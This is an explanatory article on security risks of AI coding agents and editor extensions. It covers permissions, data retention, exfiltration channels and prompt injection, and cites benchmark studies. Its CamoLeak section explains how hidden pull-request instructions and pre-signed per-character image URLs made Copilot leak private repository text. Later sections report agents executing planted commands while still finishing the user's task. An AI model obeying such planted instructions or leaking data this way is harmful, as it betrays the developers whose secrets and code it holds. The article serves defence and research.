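# Security risks of AI coding assistants: repository instruction files, editor extensions and agent tool access

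## What coding agents and editor extensions can reach

An AI coding assistant uses a large language model, a system trained on text and code, to help people write software. Early assistants suggested the next few lines while a developer typed. Newer ones, called coding agents, accept a goal in ordinary language and pursue it by reading and editing files, running commands and using the network. They do this inside the user's computer account, often on material that strangers wrote, and most of their security problems come from that combination. Editor extensions, which are add-on programs for code editors, raised a similar problem before any of them contained AI.

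Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, divide the history of coding assistants into three generations: code completion from 2020 to 2022, chat from 2022 to 2024, and agents since then. Newer products still include the older forms. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *"My productivity is boosted, but ..." Demystifying Users' Perception on AI Coding Assistants*, describe assistants that offer completion, chat and an "agent mode" that can execute terminal commands. In November 2024 they counted 1,085 AI assistants among the 66,053 extensions on the marketplace for Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor. About 90% of the assistants had appeared in 2023 and 2024.

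### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text, so it needs surrounding software, called a harness, to act. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives before its next step, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user, which ends the cycle, or a tool call, which is a structured request to do something such as read a file or run a command. The harness carries out the tool call, appends the result to the context and queries the model again. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

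Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the same cycle in Claude Code, the company's agent. In a sample session from Anthropic, a developer asks Claude Code to fix the failing tests in one file. The agent runs the test suite and gets three failures, reads the source file and its test file, edits the source, then reruns the suite and reports that all three tests pass. The developer named one file and let the agent decide what else to read and which commands to run. Each action depended on text returned by the previous one, which also makes the agent vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content the model will read while it works.

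The developer's messages are a small part of the context. Before them, Codex places definitions of the available tools, OpenAI's instructions for the model, a description of what the agent may do without asking, user instructions gathered from several sources, and the name of the current folder. File contents and command output accumulate after them as the work goes on. When the context nears its maximum length, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. Anthropic warns that this may drop specific instructions from early in a conversation, whereas Claude Code inserts the project's CLAUDE.md file, which contains standing guidance, into every request. A line in that file can therefore remain in the context after an instruction that the developer typed at the start of the session has been lost.

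Autocomplete has no such loop. It proposes a continuation of the code, which the developer keeps or discards. A bad suggestion can do damage only after someone has accepted it and run the result. Maloyan and Namiot name just two avenues of attack for that first generation of tools, poisoned training data and manipulated output. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between agents and chatbots in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*. A user can read a chatbot's wrong answer and reject it, whereas an agent may already have installed a package or changed a file by the time it reports back.

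### Inherited permissions

An operating system sets a program's permissions mainly according to the user account that started it, so an agent started by a developer can, by default, do everything the developer's account can. Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex "runs with the permissions of a real user by default". Anthropic describes what Claude Code can reach in the terminal as "Any command you could run".

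*Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools*, from the software hosting company GitLab, describes what the company's agents can reach. The agents' file tools can open only files inside the project's repository, the shared folder that holds its code and history. They also skip files that the project has marked as not for sharing, which is where developers commonly keep passwords. But the agents can also run shell commands, which can open any file the developer can, including those the file tools skip. Shell commands also receive the session's environment variables, which are named values that programs inherit from the session that starts them, often including access keys. GitLab withholds three specific tokens and passes on the other variables.

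NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists what an attacker would hope to find on a developer's machine: keys for online services, cloud account credentials, tokens in project settings files, and SSH keys for logging in to other computers. These may have nothing to do with the agent's task. Each also extends the risk beyond the machine. For example, anyone who copies a cloud credential can use it from anywhere until someone revokes it. GitLab's agents also make requests from the developer's workstation, so an internal company service that accepts connections from that workstation will accept the agent's.

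Vendors narrow this reach with approval prompts and with sandboxes, environments that limit which files and network addresses a process can use. In its default mode, for example, Codex can read files almost anywhere but can write only in the current project folder and has no internet access. These restrictions are added on top of the account, which imposes none of them itself.

Editor extensions inherit permissions in the same way. According to Microsoft's *Extension runtime security*, VS Code runs extensions with the same permissions as the editor, so an extension can read and write files, make network requests, start other programs and change the project's settings. This applies even to extensions that don't use AI. A spelling checker from the marketplace has the same access as a coding agent, and it could do harm without a model making a mistake.

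### Where agents run

Coding agents come in four main forms. Some are extensions to an ordinary editor, such as GitHub Copilot in VS Code. Others are complete editors with the agent built in, of which Cursor is the best known. Command-line agents such as Claude Code and the Codex CLI run in a terminal. Agents can also run as jobs in a continuous-integration system, which builds and tests a project automatically whenever someone submits a change.

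The loop is the same in all of them, and vendors often sell one agent in several forms. Where the commands run matters more for security. Microsoft's *Understand AI agents* lists four possibilities for VS Code: the developer's own machine, another connected computer, a container (a packaged environment partly separated from its host) or a cloud service. A continuous-integration job normally runs on a server, under an account that belongs to the project. This keeps the developer's personal files out of reach, but the job may hold credentials for changing the project's code or publishing its releases, and nobody is watching it run. GitLab's command-line agent automatically approves its own tool calls in "headless" mode, which is meant for such unattended use.

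### The parts that people add

Most agents accept additions, and the additions differ in whether they supply text for the model or commands for the machine.

An instruction file is text in a repository that agents load as guidance. Many agents share the AGENTS.md format. Kearns (2026) explains in *Writing an effective AGENTS.md* that such a file can tell an agent where the relevant code is and which commands to run, in ordinary Markdown with no mandatory sections. Large projects may have many of these files, and an agent follows the one nearest to the file it is working on. The Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after the format, counts 88 in OpenAI's main repository. A skill is a folder of written instructions for one kind of task, such as preparing a release. The model first receives only a short description of the skill and gets the full text when it uses it. Many skills also contain scripts,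 so they can supply commands as well as text.

A hook is a command that the agent software runs automatically at a set event, such as the start of a session or just before a tool call, without the model choosing to run it. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for such connections. A typical server lets the agent query a database. These servers can run on the developer's machine or on somebody else's, according to Microsoft's *Understand tools in AI agents*. The configuration for many local servers contains the shell command that starts them, so adding such a server means running that command. A plugin bundles any of these parts so a developer can install them in one step, usually from an online catalogue.

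Accounts of security flaws also use identifiers from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that gives each disclosed flaw a number beginning with a year. For example, CVE-2025-65099 refers to a flaw in Claude Code. An entry means that someone found and registered a flaw in a particular product, whether or not anyone has used it in an attack.

### A worked example: "run the tests"

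Suppose a developer finds a useful project online, clones it (downloads a copy of the repository), opens the folder with a coding agent and types "run the tests". Liu and colleagues say it is now normal in software development for an agent to open an unfamiliar codebase, install what it needs and run the tests. The following table shows a typical course of events.

| Stage | What the agent or its software reads or runs | Who wrote it |
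|---|---|---|
| Opening the folder | Reads project settings and instruction files; may run hooks and start MCP servers that the settings name | The repository's owner, and anyone whose changes the owner accepted |
| Building the context | Reads the vendor's instructions, the descriptions of connected tools and the request | The agent's vendor, the providers of those tools, the developer |
| Finding the test command | Reads the README (the project's introductory page), the instruction file and the build files | The owner and accepted contributors |
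| Installing dependencies | Downloads other people's packages and may run their installation scripts | The packages' publishers; a registry delivers the files |
| Running the tests | Executes the test files, the project's code and the packages | The owner, accepted contributors and package publishers |
| Reading the result | Adds the test output to the context | The authors of whatever code printed it |

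On a machine without a sandbox, every command in the table runs with the developer's permissions, although the developer wrote only three words of the input. Installed editor extensions run with the same permissions. Providers of connected tools also supply some of the model's input, even though the request doesn't involve their tools. Codex sends the model the definitions of all its tools. By default, Claude Code sends only the tools' names and each server's general instructions until the model requests a particular tool.

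Part of this danger exists without an agent. A developer who typed the test command by hand would run the same installation scripts and tests, and a malicious script would do the same harm. NVIDIA's security team observes that coding agents perform "arbitrary code execution by design", because nobody can learn whether a program passes its tests without running it. An agent adds risk because what it reads, such as test output or a README that a person might skim, becomes input to a system that can run commands. The agent also chooses the commands, perhaps with nobody checking them first.

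An attacker can therefore use either hostile text or hostile code. Hostile text works only if it influences the model, so the attack fails if the model resists it. Hostile code in a hook, an installation script or a test can run without influencing the model, and once it has started, even a model with perfect judgement offers no protection.

### Who can attack

The table's right-hand column gives four positions from which someone could attack the developer. They differ in what the attacker can write.

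The repository owner has the most control, choosing the settings, hooks, instruction files, tests and list of packages to install. A malicious owner's main difficulty is getting a victim to open the project.

An outside contributor has no control over those files. But on a public project, almost anyone can usually report a problem in an issue, comment on one, or propose a change through a pull request. In the example above, a contributor's work reaches the developer only if the owner has accepted it. That protection disappears when a developer asks an agent to look into an issue, because the model then reads the contributor's words directly. It also disappears when a developer downloads an unaccepted pull request to test it, and for that session the contributor can supply nearly everything an owner could.

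People who publish packages, extensions, skills or plugins write code that runs on the machine of everyone who installs it, and they can usually send out updates later.

The operator of a registry or tool server controls what the service delivers. The operator of a registry, from which developers download packages or extensions, could substitute a different file for the one the publisher uploaded. A remote MCP server generates each reply on request, and its operator can change what it returns, so a developer who inspected the server last month knows little about what it will return today.

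Maloyan and Namiot sort attackers differently, into three levels of increasing capability: those who can place content where an agent will read it, those who can also publish tools, and those who can also intercept network traffic. Their lowest level covers outside contributors but has no separate place for an owner, who can do much more than place text, such as setting hooks and test scripts. Their starting assumptions still hold for all four positions. The attacker cannot alter the vendor's instructions to the model or intercept the conversation between user and agent, and can reach the developer's machine only through what the agent exposes (or, for extensions, what the editor exposes). An attacker can also take over someone else's position, for example by obtaining an honest publisher's password, and then do whatever that publisher could.

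The trust decisions VS Code asks users to make match these positions only partly. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* lists four things a user can choose to trust: a project folder, an extension publisher, an MCP server and a network destination. Trusting a folder also covers the MCP servers named in its configuration files, so one click can extend trust to both the repository owner and a server operator the owner chose. The list does not include outside contributors. An issue written by a stranger arrives through a service the developer has already authorised, and Microsoft cautions that content from such a service is not automatically a trustworthy instruction.

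## How code, files and secrets reach the model and leave the machine

Most coding agents send their context to a model on a provider's servers, so code leaves the developer's machine many times in an ordinary session, even without an attacker. In *Is your coding agent uploading all your code?*, Arize compared the data policies of five popular agents and concluded that none is truly local. Claude Code, for example, runs commands on the developer's machine but sends their output to the provider.

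### Assembling the context

Autocomplete uses little code, mainly the lines around the cursor and parts of other open files. Chat assistants add the developer's question and any files attached to it. Coding agents gather most of their material by searching the project, opening files and running commands. Cursor's agent can search and read files without approval by default, according to Cursor's *Agent security*. The model's searches and file reads therefore largely determine which parts of a project go to the provider.

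Searching a large project quickly usually requires an index. Until mid-2026 Cursor built one on its own servers, and an earlier version of Cursor's *Privacy and Data Governance* explains how. The editor uploaded the code, and the server converted it into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage. Cursor then discarded the code and kept the embeddings, along with disguised file paths and line numbers. When a developer asked a question, Cursor converted it into an embedding and looked for the closest matches. This search returned only locations, so the editor read the matching lines from the developer's disk and sent them to the model.

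Cursor maintained that nobody could turn the embeddings back into source code. But Willison (2025) wrote that the design reminded him of the paper *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. If that holds for code, a stolen index of embeddings could reveal much of a project without containing any of its source.

Cursor has since dropped this design. It had removed indexing from its documentation by 8 July 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026). In the company's forum thread *What do you think about Cursor removing the codebase indexing settings?*, Cursor's staff told Alphayellowcat that models had become so good at ordinary text search that searching by meaning no longer helped much. Cursor now keeps a text index on the developer's machine, inside the project's Git folder, and computes no embeddings. This removes one upload, but the passages a search finds still go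 to the model. Copilot still searches by meaning, and GitHub (2026) extended that feature to any workspace in the spring.

The same set of Copilot releases gave agents read and write access to any open terminal, so output from a command the developer ran earlier for another purpose can also reach the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI's Codex for Mac now watches your screen to build context* describes Chronicle, a Codex feature that periodically captures the screen and sends the screenshots to OpenAI's servers. The servers turn them into text summaries, which Codex saves on the Mac for later sessions.

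### What providers receive and keep

According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, Claude Code sends every prompt to Anthropic and receives every model output over an encrypted connection. The prompts include any file contents and command output the agent has gathered. Anthropic also collects operational measurements, such as response times, but these contain no code or file paths.

Cursor sends prompts and code to its own servers, where it assembles the final prompt, and then to the provider of the chosen model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* notes that requests pass through Cursor's servers even when developers use their own API key, so at least two companies handle the code.

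How long providers keep this data depends on the account, the settings and the model. Some customers have zero data retention, which means the provider does not store prompts or responses after it has answered. The table below combines Anthropic's and Cursor's terms, including those in Anthropic's *Zero data retention* and the current version of Cursor's *Privacy and Data Governance*.

| Arrangement | What the companies keep |
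|---|---|
| Claude Code, personal plan, user allows training | Anthropic keeps data for 5 years |
| Claude Code, personal plan, user refuses training | Anthropic keeps data for 30 days |
| Claude Code, standard commercial terms | Anthropic keeps data for 30 days |
| Claude Code with zero data retention | Nothing after the response, except where the law or misuse requires it; up to 2 years for sessions flagged for a policy violation |
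| Cursor, Privacy Mode on, most models | Model providers keep nothing unless an abuse detector flags the request |
| Cursor, Privacy Mode off | Cursor may store code, prompts and editing actions, and may train models on them |

Anthropic's strongest models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, are an exception to the zero-retention terms. Under a policy in force since 9 June 2026, Anthropic keeps their prompts and outputs for 30 days to support safety work, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Its *API and data retention* allows exceptions only with Anthropic's express authorisation. Personal plans keep their existing terms. For customers with Privacy Mode on, Cursor blocks requests to the Fable models until an administrator accepts the retention policy. A company that insists on zero retention may therefore have to use a less capable model.

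A provider that does not train on customers' data may still store it. OpenAI does not train on data sent through its API unless the customer opts in, but its abuse-monitoring logs may contain prompts and responses, according to OpenAI's *Your data*.

Developers can create further copies without thinking about retention. By default, Claude Code keeps a plain-text transcript of each session on the developer's disk for 30 days. If a developer sends a report with the feedback command, Anthropic receives the full conversation, including code, and keeps it for 5 years. Anthropic may also ask for a transcript after a satisfaction survey. If the developer agrees, Claude Code removes text that matches known key formats but uploads source code unchanged, and Anthropic keeps the transcript for up to 6 months.

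Agents that run in the cloud need the whole repository, including files they never open. Claude Code on the web copies the repository into a virtual machine that Anthropic manages. Cursor stores encrypted copies while its Cloud Agents work, then deletes the copies.

### What ignore files and exclusions cover

Developers can set an assistant to ignore certain files. Cursor users list them in a file named .cursorignore, and Copilot's business customers can set content exclusions on GitHub. Both methods restrict only particular features of the product, and an agent may be able to read an excluded file without using those features.

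Cursor's agent cannot open an ignored file with its file-reading tool. Cursor's *Ignore files* warns that terminal commands and MCP tools may still read the file, because they run outside the controls on that tool. GitLab's agents have a similar gap. Cursor's *LLM Safety and Controls* describes .cursorignore as a convenience and "not a security boundary", and recommends file permissions or encryption for sensitive data. Companies can also add hooks that scan each file before the agent reads it, or each prompt before it leaves the machine. Cursor's sample hooks look for text in the format of a key or password setting, so they would miss secrets in other formats.

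Cursor seems to have changed how it handles .env files during 2026. Many projects keep passwords in these files and list them in .gitignore, which tells Git to leave them out of the repository. In an older forum thread, *Cursor does not ignore files in .gitignore*, Cursor's staff acknowledged that .gitignore and the default ignore list applied only to indexing, so the agent could still read a .env file that its owner believed was off limits. Cursor now states that it ignores .env files by default and respects .gitignore, but older versions may not have that protection.

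Copilot's exclusions keep a file out of inline suggestions, ordinary chat answers and code reviews, but support in its agents came later and remains uneven. In April 2026, GitHub's *Configuring content exclusion for your repository* listed the command-line tool, the cloud coding agent and agent mode in editors as not supporting exclusions. The command-line tool and the Copilot app began to apply them in September, according to GitHub's *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026). That announcement did not cover agent mode in editors, which GitHub still listed as unsupported in late August, so the same exclusion could work in a developer's terminal but not in their editor's agent mode. The cloud agent "can see and update excluded files", according to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*.

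Exclusions have smaller gaps even where Copilot supports them. The editor may pass on information derived from an excluded file, such as the type of a variable defined there. Exclusions also do not apply to symbolic links, which point to files stored elsewhere.

### How secrets enter the context

Suppose a developer asks an agent why a program cannot connect to its database. The agent opens the settings file to check the server's address. The password is on the next line, so the harness adds both to the context and sends them to the provider. The agent then runs the program, which fails and prints its full connection details, adding the password to the context again.

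Nobody has attacked anything, and reading the settings was a sensible way to do the task. Telling the agent to ignore the settings file would have prevented the first disclosure but not the second, because the program needs that file and prints part of it. Once the password is in the context, the harness can send it again with each later request, at least until it summarises the conversation. A copy may also remain in a transcript on disk after the developer removes the password from the project.

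An agent's tools often come with secrets of their own. An MCP server that queries a database needs a credential, and people following the instructions for many servers write it directly into a configuration file. GitGuardian, a company that scans for leaked credentials, counted 24,008 unique secrets in the MCP configuration files it studied for *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*. That total doesn't show how common storing credentials this way is. An agent that opens such a file while fixing a connection problem will send the credential to the model.

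The files are also exposed to other software on the machine. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) describes MCP programs that stored credentials unencrypted in predictable locations. Malware could collect them, backup software could copy them to a cloud service, and other users of a shared computer might be able to read them.

### Authorised disclosure and theft

When an assistant sends a database password to the model provider, the developer has disclosed it to a company they chose to use, under terms they accepted. That may be careless, but it is not exfiltration, the unauthorised sending of data out of a machine or account. Retention terms and promises about training limit what the provider does with the data, but they don't restrict an attacker who steals it.

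The person using the agent isn't always entitled to let the provider store the code. Anthropic's zero-retention arrangement covers only requests made through the organisation that has it. An employee who signs in with a personal account sends the employer's code under that account's terms, which can allow Anthropic to keep it for 5 years.

A vendor may also collect more than it has disclosed. Arize describes network recordings from 2026 that showed SpaceXAI's coding agent sending and storing code without telling users. In a later test, the agent's privacy command changed a retention setting, but full session records continued to upload. Elon Musk promised to delete the earlier uploads, but no independent audit has confirmed the deletion, and it is unknown whether anyone viewed the code or trained a model on it. Some editor extensions secretly upload code to parties the user never chose, as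 in a case that a commenter raised on security writer Bruce Schneier's blog.

### Exfiltration channels

An exfiltration channel is any route that can carry data from a machine or account to a place where an attacker can read it. Agents use many such routes for legitimate work, so removing them all would make agents less useful.

A web request is the most direct way for data to leave the machine. A web address can contain data as well as a destination, so requesting a page can send a secret to whoever runs the site, whatever the page contains. Before Claude Code's web tool fetches a page, it checks the site's hostname against a blocklist that Anthropic maintains. It sends Anthropic only the hostname, so the check can recognise a known malicious site but cannot detect a secret in the rest of the address.

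Shell commands create more ways for data to leave the machine, because any installed program with network access can send a file. Calls to a remote MCP server also pass data to the server's operator. Maloyan and Namiot describe Log-To-Leak, an attack in which the model sends private information to a tool that supposedly only keeps logs.

Agents can also post text to an issue or pull request. If an agent's access token covers both private and public repositories, the agent can copy private content into a public one. Maloyan and Namiot report an attack on GitHub's MCP server that could leak data through a pull request. Blocking unfamiliar addresses would not prevent this, because the data goes to GitHub, which the developer already uses.

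Secrets also reach public repositories by accident. GitGuardian found that code changes co-written with Claude Code leaked secrets at about twice the rate of all public changes on GitHub. The agent may not be the cause, since its users may have different habits or work on different kinds of projects, and GitGuardian stresses the human factor.

Images and schemas can carry data off the machine without the model making a tool call. If a reply contains an image's address, the chat window may request the image as soon as it displays the reply. An editor may also download a schema, which defines what a settings file can contain, from an address written in that file. Approval prompts for tool calls would not appear for either request. Network limits, such as Codex's default of no internet access, can close some of these channels, but the harness must still send the context to the model.

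### CamoLeak

Several chat assistants had leaked data through images before the best-known Copilot case. Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat* discusses an earlier flaw in Copilot Chat for VS Code and lists similar ones in ChatGPT, Google Bard and Amazon Q. Each assistant could see private data, read text from untrusted sources and display images. GitHub fixed the VS Code flaw by blocking images from untrusted domains.

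In June 2025 Omer Mayraz, a researcher at the security company Legit Security, found that data could leak through GitHub's own domain. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* concerns Copilot Chat, which answers questions about code and pull requests on GitHub's website. Mayraz put instructions in the description of a pull request, in a form that GitHub did not display. When another user asked Copilot to explain the pull request, it followed the instructions. Copilot had that user's permissions, so it could also read the user's private repositories.

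Mayraz still had to get the data out. GitHub's website blocked images from outside domains unless they passed through Camo, GitHub's image relay. Camo accepted only addresses that GitHub had signed, which should have prevented an attacker from putting stolen data into a new address during the attack. Mayraz got around this by obtaining signed addresses in advance, one for each character. The planted instructions made Copilot display the images that matched the private text, in order, though the user could not see them. The sequence of image requests reaching Mayraz's server revealed the text.

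Mayraz extracted the description of an undisclosed security flaw from a private project. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* reported that the data also included keys for Amazon's cloud service. Legit Security rated the vulnerability's severity 9.6 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. GitHub reported that it had turned off all image display in Copilot Chat, fixing the problem by 14 August 2025. The findings became public in October.

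OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025) classifies the case as an incident that caused harm, but Legit Security describes only a demonstration involving one of its own private repositories and reports no theft from other users.

Turning off images stopped data from leaking through them but did not make the model better at recognising planted instructions. Mayraz had also used such instructions to make Copilot recommend a malicious package and put private data into a link that would leak it if clicked. Neither attack depended on displaying an image.

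## Why an agent may obey text it was only meant to read

Indirect prompt injection works when an agent follows instructions planted in text it was only meant to read. The text may be a file, web page or tool result, whereas in direct prompt injection the user types the instructions. Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, in which an attacker gets a database to run commands submitted as data. Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form in 2023 and demonstrated it against deployed systems.

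Computer scientists have an older name for the underlying failure, the "confused deputy" problem. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using authority which that person lacks. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with a story about a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder that held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. A user with no access to the folder told the compiler to save its debugging output to the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records. The compiler had permission to write to that file and the user had permission to name an output file, but the system did not track whose authority covered which request.

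A coding agent can be a deputy in the same sense. In the CamoLeak demonstration, Mayraz could not open another user's private repositories, but Copilot could, and text Mayraz had written directed Copilot to those repositories. Hardy's remedy was to tie permission to the request, so that the compiler would open a user's file with only that user's authority. This is hard to do for an agent because its next step may depend on everything in the context, and nobody can reliably trace that step to the passage that prompted it.

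### The argument

The case that coding agents are open to this attack has four premises:

1. Instructions and data reach the model in one sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes.
2. The model does not reliably tell the instructions from the data.
3. The agent reads text that an attacker can write.
4. The agent holds permissions that the attacker lacks.

If all four are true, an attacker can sometimes use the agent's permissions just by writing text. The last two follow from how people use coding agents, which open strangers' repositories from inside a developer's account.

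A language model receives instructions and data in the same sequence of tokens. A well-written program, by contrast, sends a database the command and the customer's details separately, so if a customer types a command into the surname field, the database stores it as a surname and doesn't run it. The harness around a language model does mark where the user's message ends and a tool's result begins, but these marks are also tokens in the sequence. The model learned during training how much weight to give them, and nothing outside the model enforces the boundary.

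Agents are useful largely because they act on what they find in files, so vendors could not solve this by training them to ignore every instruction they read. A README gives the command that builds the project, an error message names a missing package, and an instruction file lists the tests to run. Advice to install a certain package before running the tests can be worded identically whether it is sound or hostile. To tell which it is, the agent must work out who wrote the advice and whether the user would want it followed.

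That leaves the second premise as the one that better models could overturn, and AI companies have trained their models with that aim.

### Training models to rank instructions by source

In 2024 Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an "instruction hierarchy". As Maloyan and Namiot summarise it, the system prompt has the highest priority, followed by the user's instructions, then tool output and other outside content. The model is trained on examples in which lower-level text conflicts with higher-level instructions, and it learns to disregard the lower-level text in such cases.

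Maloyan and Namiot conclude that this reduces attacks without eliminating them. They cite Anthropic's tests, in which Claude 3.7, a model from early 2025, blocked 88% of injections, and they expect attackers who adapt to the model to do better.

A ranking helps most when the conflict is obvious. If a user asks for a summary of a web page and the page contains an instruction to send an email, the email is clearly not part of the request. But a planted instruction can look like an ordinary setup step, which doesn't conflict with anything the user said. The ranking also depends on the harness assigning each text the right level. Agents load instruction files as guidance to follow, so a stranger's AGENTS.md may carry more authority than the same words on a stranger's web page.

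### When obedience becomes dangerous

An agent that obeys planted text does little harm if it has no data to steal and no power to act. In 2025 Willison used the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can send information out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, even if the model readily obeys planted text.

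Coding agents often meet all three conditions with their ordinary settings. The private data may be the source code itself or a key stored elsewhere on the machine, and it can leave through any of the channels described in the previous section. Willison's conditions cover only data theft, though, and an agent with no network connection can still delete files or add a hidden vulnerability to the code.

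Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", from October 2025, covers those cases too. It also lists three properties: the agent processes untrustworthy input, can access sensitive systems or private data, and can make changes or communicate externally. Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of them in a session. If a task needs all three, the agent should have human supervision or another reliable check.

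Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug reported by a stranger. The report is untrusted, the developer's account holds credentials, and the agent can run commands, so the session has all three properties. The developer could comply with the rule by moving the work to a machine without credentials or other private data, or by approving the agent's actions. A session with only two of the properties can still cause harm, as Willison pointed out when Meta published the rule. An agent that reads hostile text and can make changes may do damage without touching any private data.

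Neither rule relies on the model to detect an attack. Whether developers need such rules depends on how often models fail to detect one. Researchers were measuring this failure rate for other kinds of agent by 2024, and large tests of coding agents followed in 2025.

### AIShellJack

In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the first large test on coding agents. Their program, AIShellJack, plants an instruction in a rules file, opens a project in an editor, gives the agent an innocent task and records the commands the agent runs. They prepared 314 payloads, the hostile part of an attack, covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what intruders do to computer systems. Most payloads described an action in neutral language and left the agent to work out the command.

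The researchers used five public codebases of 1,400 to 10,000 lines each. The user always asked the assistant to refactor the project, which means reorganising its code without changing what it does. When Cursor chose the model automatically, attacks succeeded in 66.9% to 84.1% of runs, depending on the codebase.

Among the editor and model combinations tested on one TypeScript project, attacks succeeded most often against Cursor's automatic setting (83.4%) and least often against Copilot running Gemini 2.5 Pro (41.1%). Claude 4 Sonnet followed the planted instructions in 69.1% of runs in Cursor and 52.2% in Copilot, so the software around the model made a difference of about 17 percentage points.

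Among the larger categories, payloads that gathered information about the machine succeeded most often, at 91.1%. Those that tried to send data out succeeded least often, at 55.6%, though there were only nine. Maloyan and Namiot's survey instead lists sending data out as the most successful goal, at 84%. They seem to have mistaken the range across editors and codebases for a range across goals.

Several design choices affect these percentages. The researchers set both editors to run commands without asking, so no developer could refuse. They ran each case once, so the variation between repeated runs is unknown. They also counted a run as a success even if the agent executed only a relevant part of the intended command. In a sample that two of the researchers checked by hand, 89.6% of the successful attacks had completed the malicious action, so this last choice had a limited effect.

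Some attacks did not require automatic approval either. In another test, the planted instructions were to put the hostile action into the project's own source code, where it would run the next time someone started the program. The agent wrote code containing the malicious pattern in 277 of 314 cases.

A smaller experiment with 20 payloads tested the effects of the developer's request and the planted wording separately. Rephrasing the request or changing the task made little difference, and 15 to 19 of the 20 attacks worked each time. The original payloads presented the hostile action as a necessary part of the job. When the researchers removed the wording that gave the action priority, none of the attacks worked, and when they removed almost all of the framing, only one did. When they moved the full text to another part of the file, 19 still worked.

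So the agents acted on text that resembled a genuine project rule, rather than running every command they came across. This supports the premise that models don't reliably separate instructions from data, but it also means that a few words can cut an attack's success rate from three-quarters to zero. The models in the study date from 2025, and their makers have replaced them several times since.

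### Tests from 2026

*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to write attacks on agents that keep instructions, memory notes and skills from one session to the next. The model generated the user's task, the hostile text, and the files and simulated websites for each case, for no more than $0.10 per successful case. Of the 330 cases in the resulting benchmark, 150 tested whether outside text could lead an agent to write a hostile instruction into the files it keeps between sessions. Another 150 began with the instruction already in place and tested whether the agent acted on it during a later task. The other 30 were ordinary injections within a single session.

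Codex with GPT-5.4 failed in 65% of the cases that tested planting and 65% of those that tested acting. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed in 26.7% and 21.7%, respectively. The same Claude model failed much more often in OpenClaw, a general-purpose personal agent, at 62.0% and 69.3%. Claude Code also finished fewer of the legitimate tasks than OpenClaw did, so some attacks on it may have been unsuccessful because the agent never got far enough to carry them out.

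The location of the planted text also mattered. Li and colleagues found that when the hostile instruction was already in place, agents acted on it most often if it was in AGENTS.md, at an average of 50.9% across the harnesses compared. They attribute this to the authority that agents give the file.

Li and colleagues measured these rates only on attacks that had already worked on a trial agent, as about 20% of the generated planting cases and 46% of the acting cases had. The 65% for Codex is therefore the share of these attacks that also worked on Codex. The sample may also have been small, since 65% of 150 is not a whole number and the percentages for both coding agents would fit 60 cases per stage.

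*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did not select attacks in this way for its main test. It combined 40 realistic tasks with 56 attacks, ran the combinations in which the task offered a suitable place for the planted text, and tested 19 models over 26,220 runs without defences. On average, attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs according to a judge model, and in 15.4% according to automatic checks for concrete evidence, such as altered files. The judge may have missed some successful attacks, since it tended to find fewer than human reviewers did.

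The averages for individual models ran from 3.2% to 41.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading this as resistance, because a spending limit cut its runs short. GPT-5 failed in 26.3% of runs, about twice the rate of the later GPT-5.4 and three times that of the smaller GPT-5 Nano. GPT-5 often treated a planted instruction as a prerequisite for the task and carried it out along with the requested work. It also completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a developer who checked only that the work was done would usually have missed the attack. No model explicitly refused in more than 1% of runs.

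*INFUSE* also directly tests whether models separate instructions from data better with help. Nguyen and colleagues chose attacks and tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable, with an average attack success rate of 58.2%. Labelling each piece of tool output as tool output lowered the rate by 32.5 percentage points. Explicit warnings against following embedded instructions lowered it to 14.3%. The models could evidently draw the distinction much better than they did by default, though still not reliably. The warnings also made one model noticeably worse at its legitimate tasks.

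All the main results came from a very simple harness that gives the model only a command line. To see whether they held elsewhere, Nguyen and colleagues replayed 456 successful attacks in Claude Code and the Codex CLI, keeping the model and the task the same. Only 102, or 22.4%, worked again. The harness therefore strongly affects the result, but the replay does not show that Claude Code and Codex are safer overall, because it left out attacks that had failed in the simple harness and might have succeeded in the others.

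### The same model in a browser and in a coding agent

*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) compared two kinds of work using the same models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In the browser test, agents carried out tasks such as submitting a leave request on simulated websites that contained hand-written attacks. None of the 140 attacks succeeded, though the 95% confidence interval allows for a true success rate as high as 2.6%.

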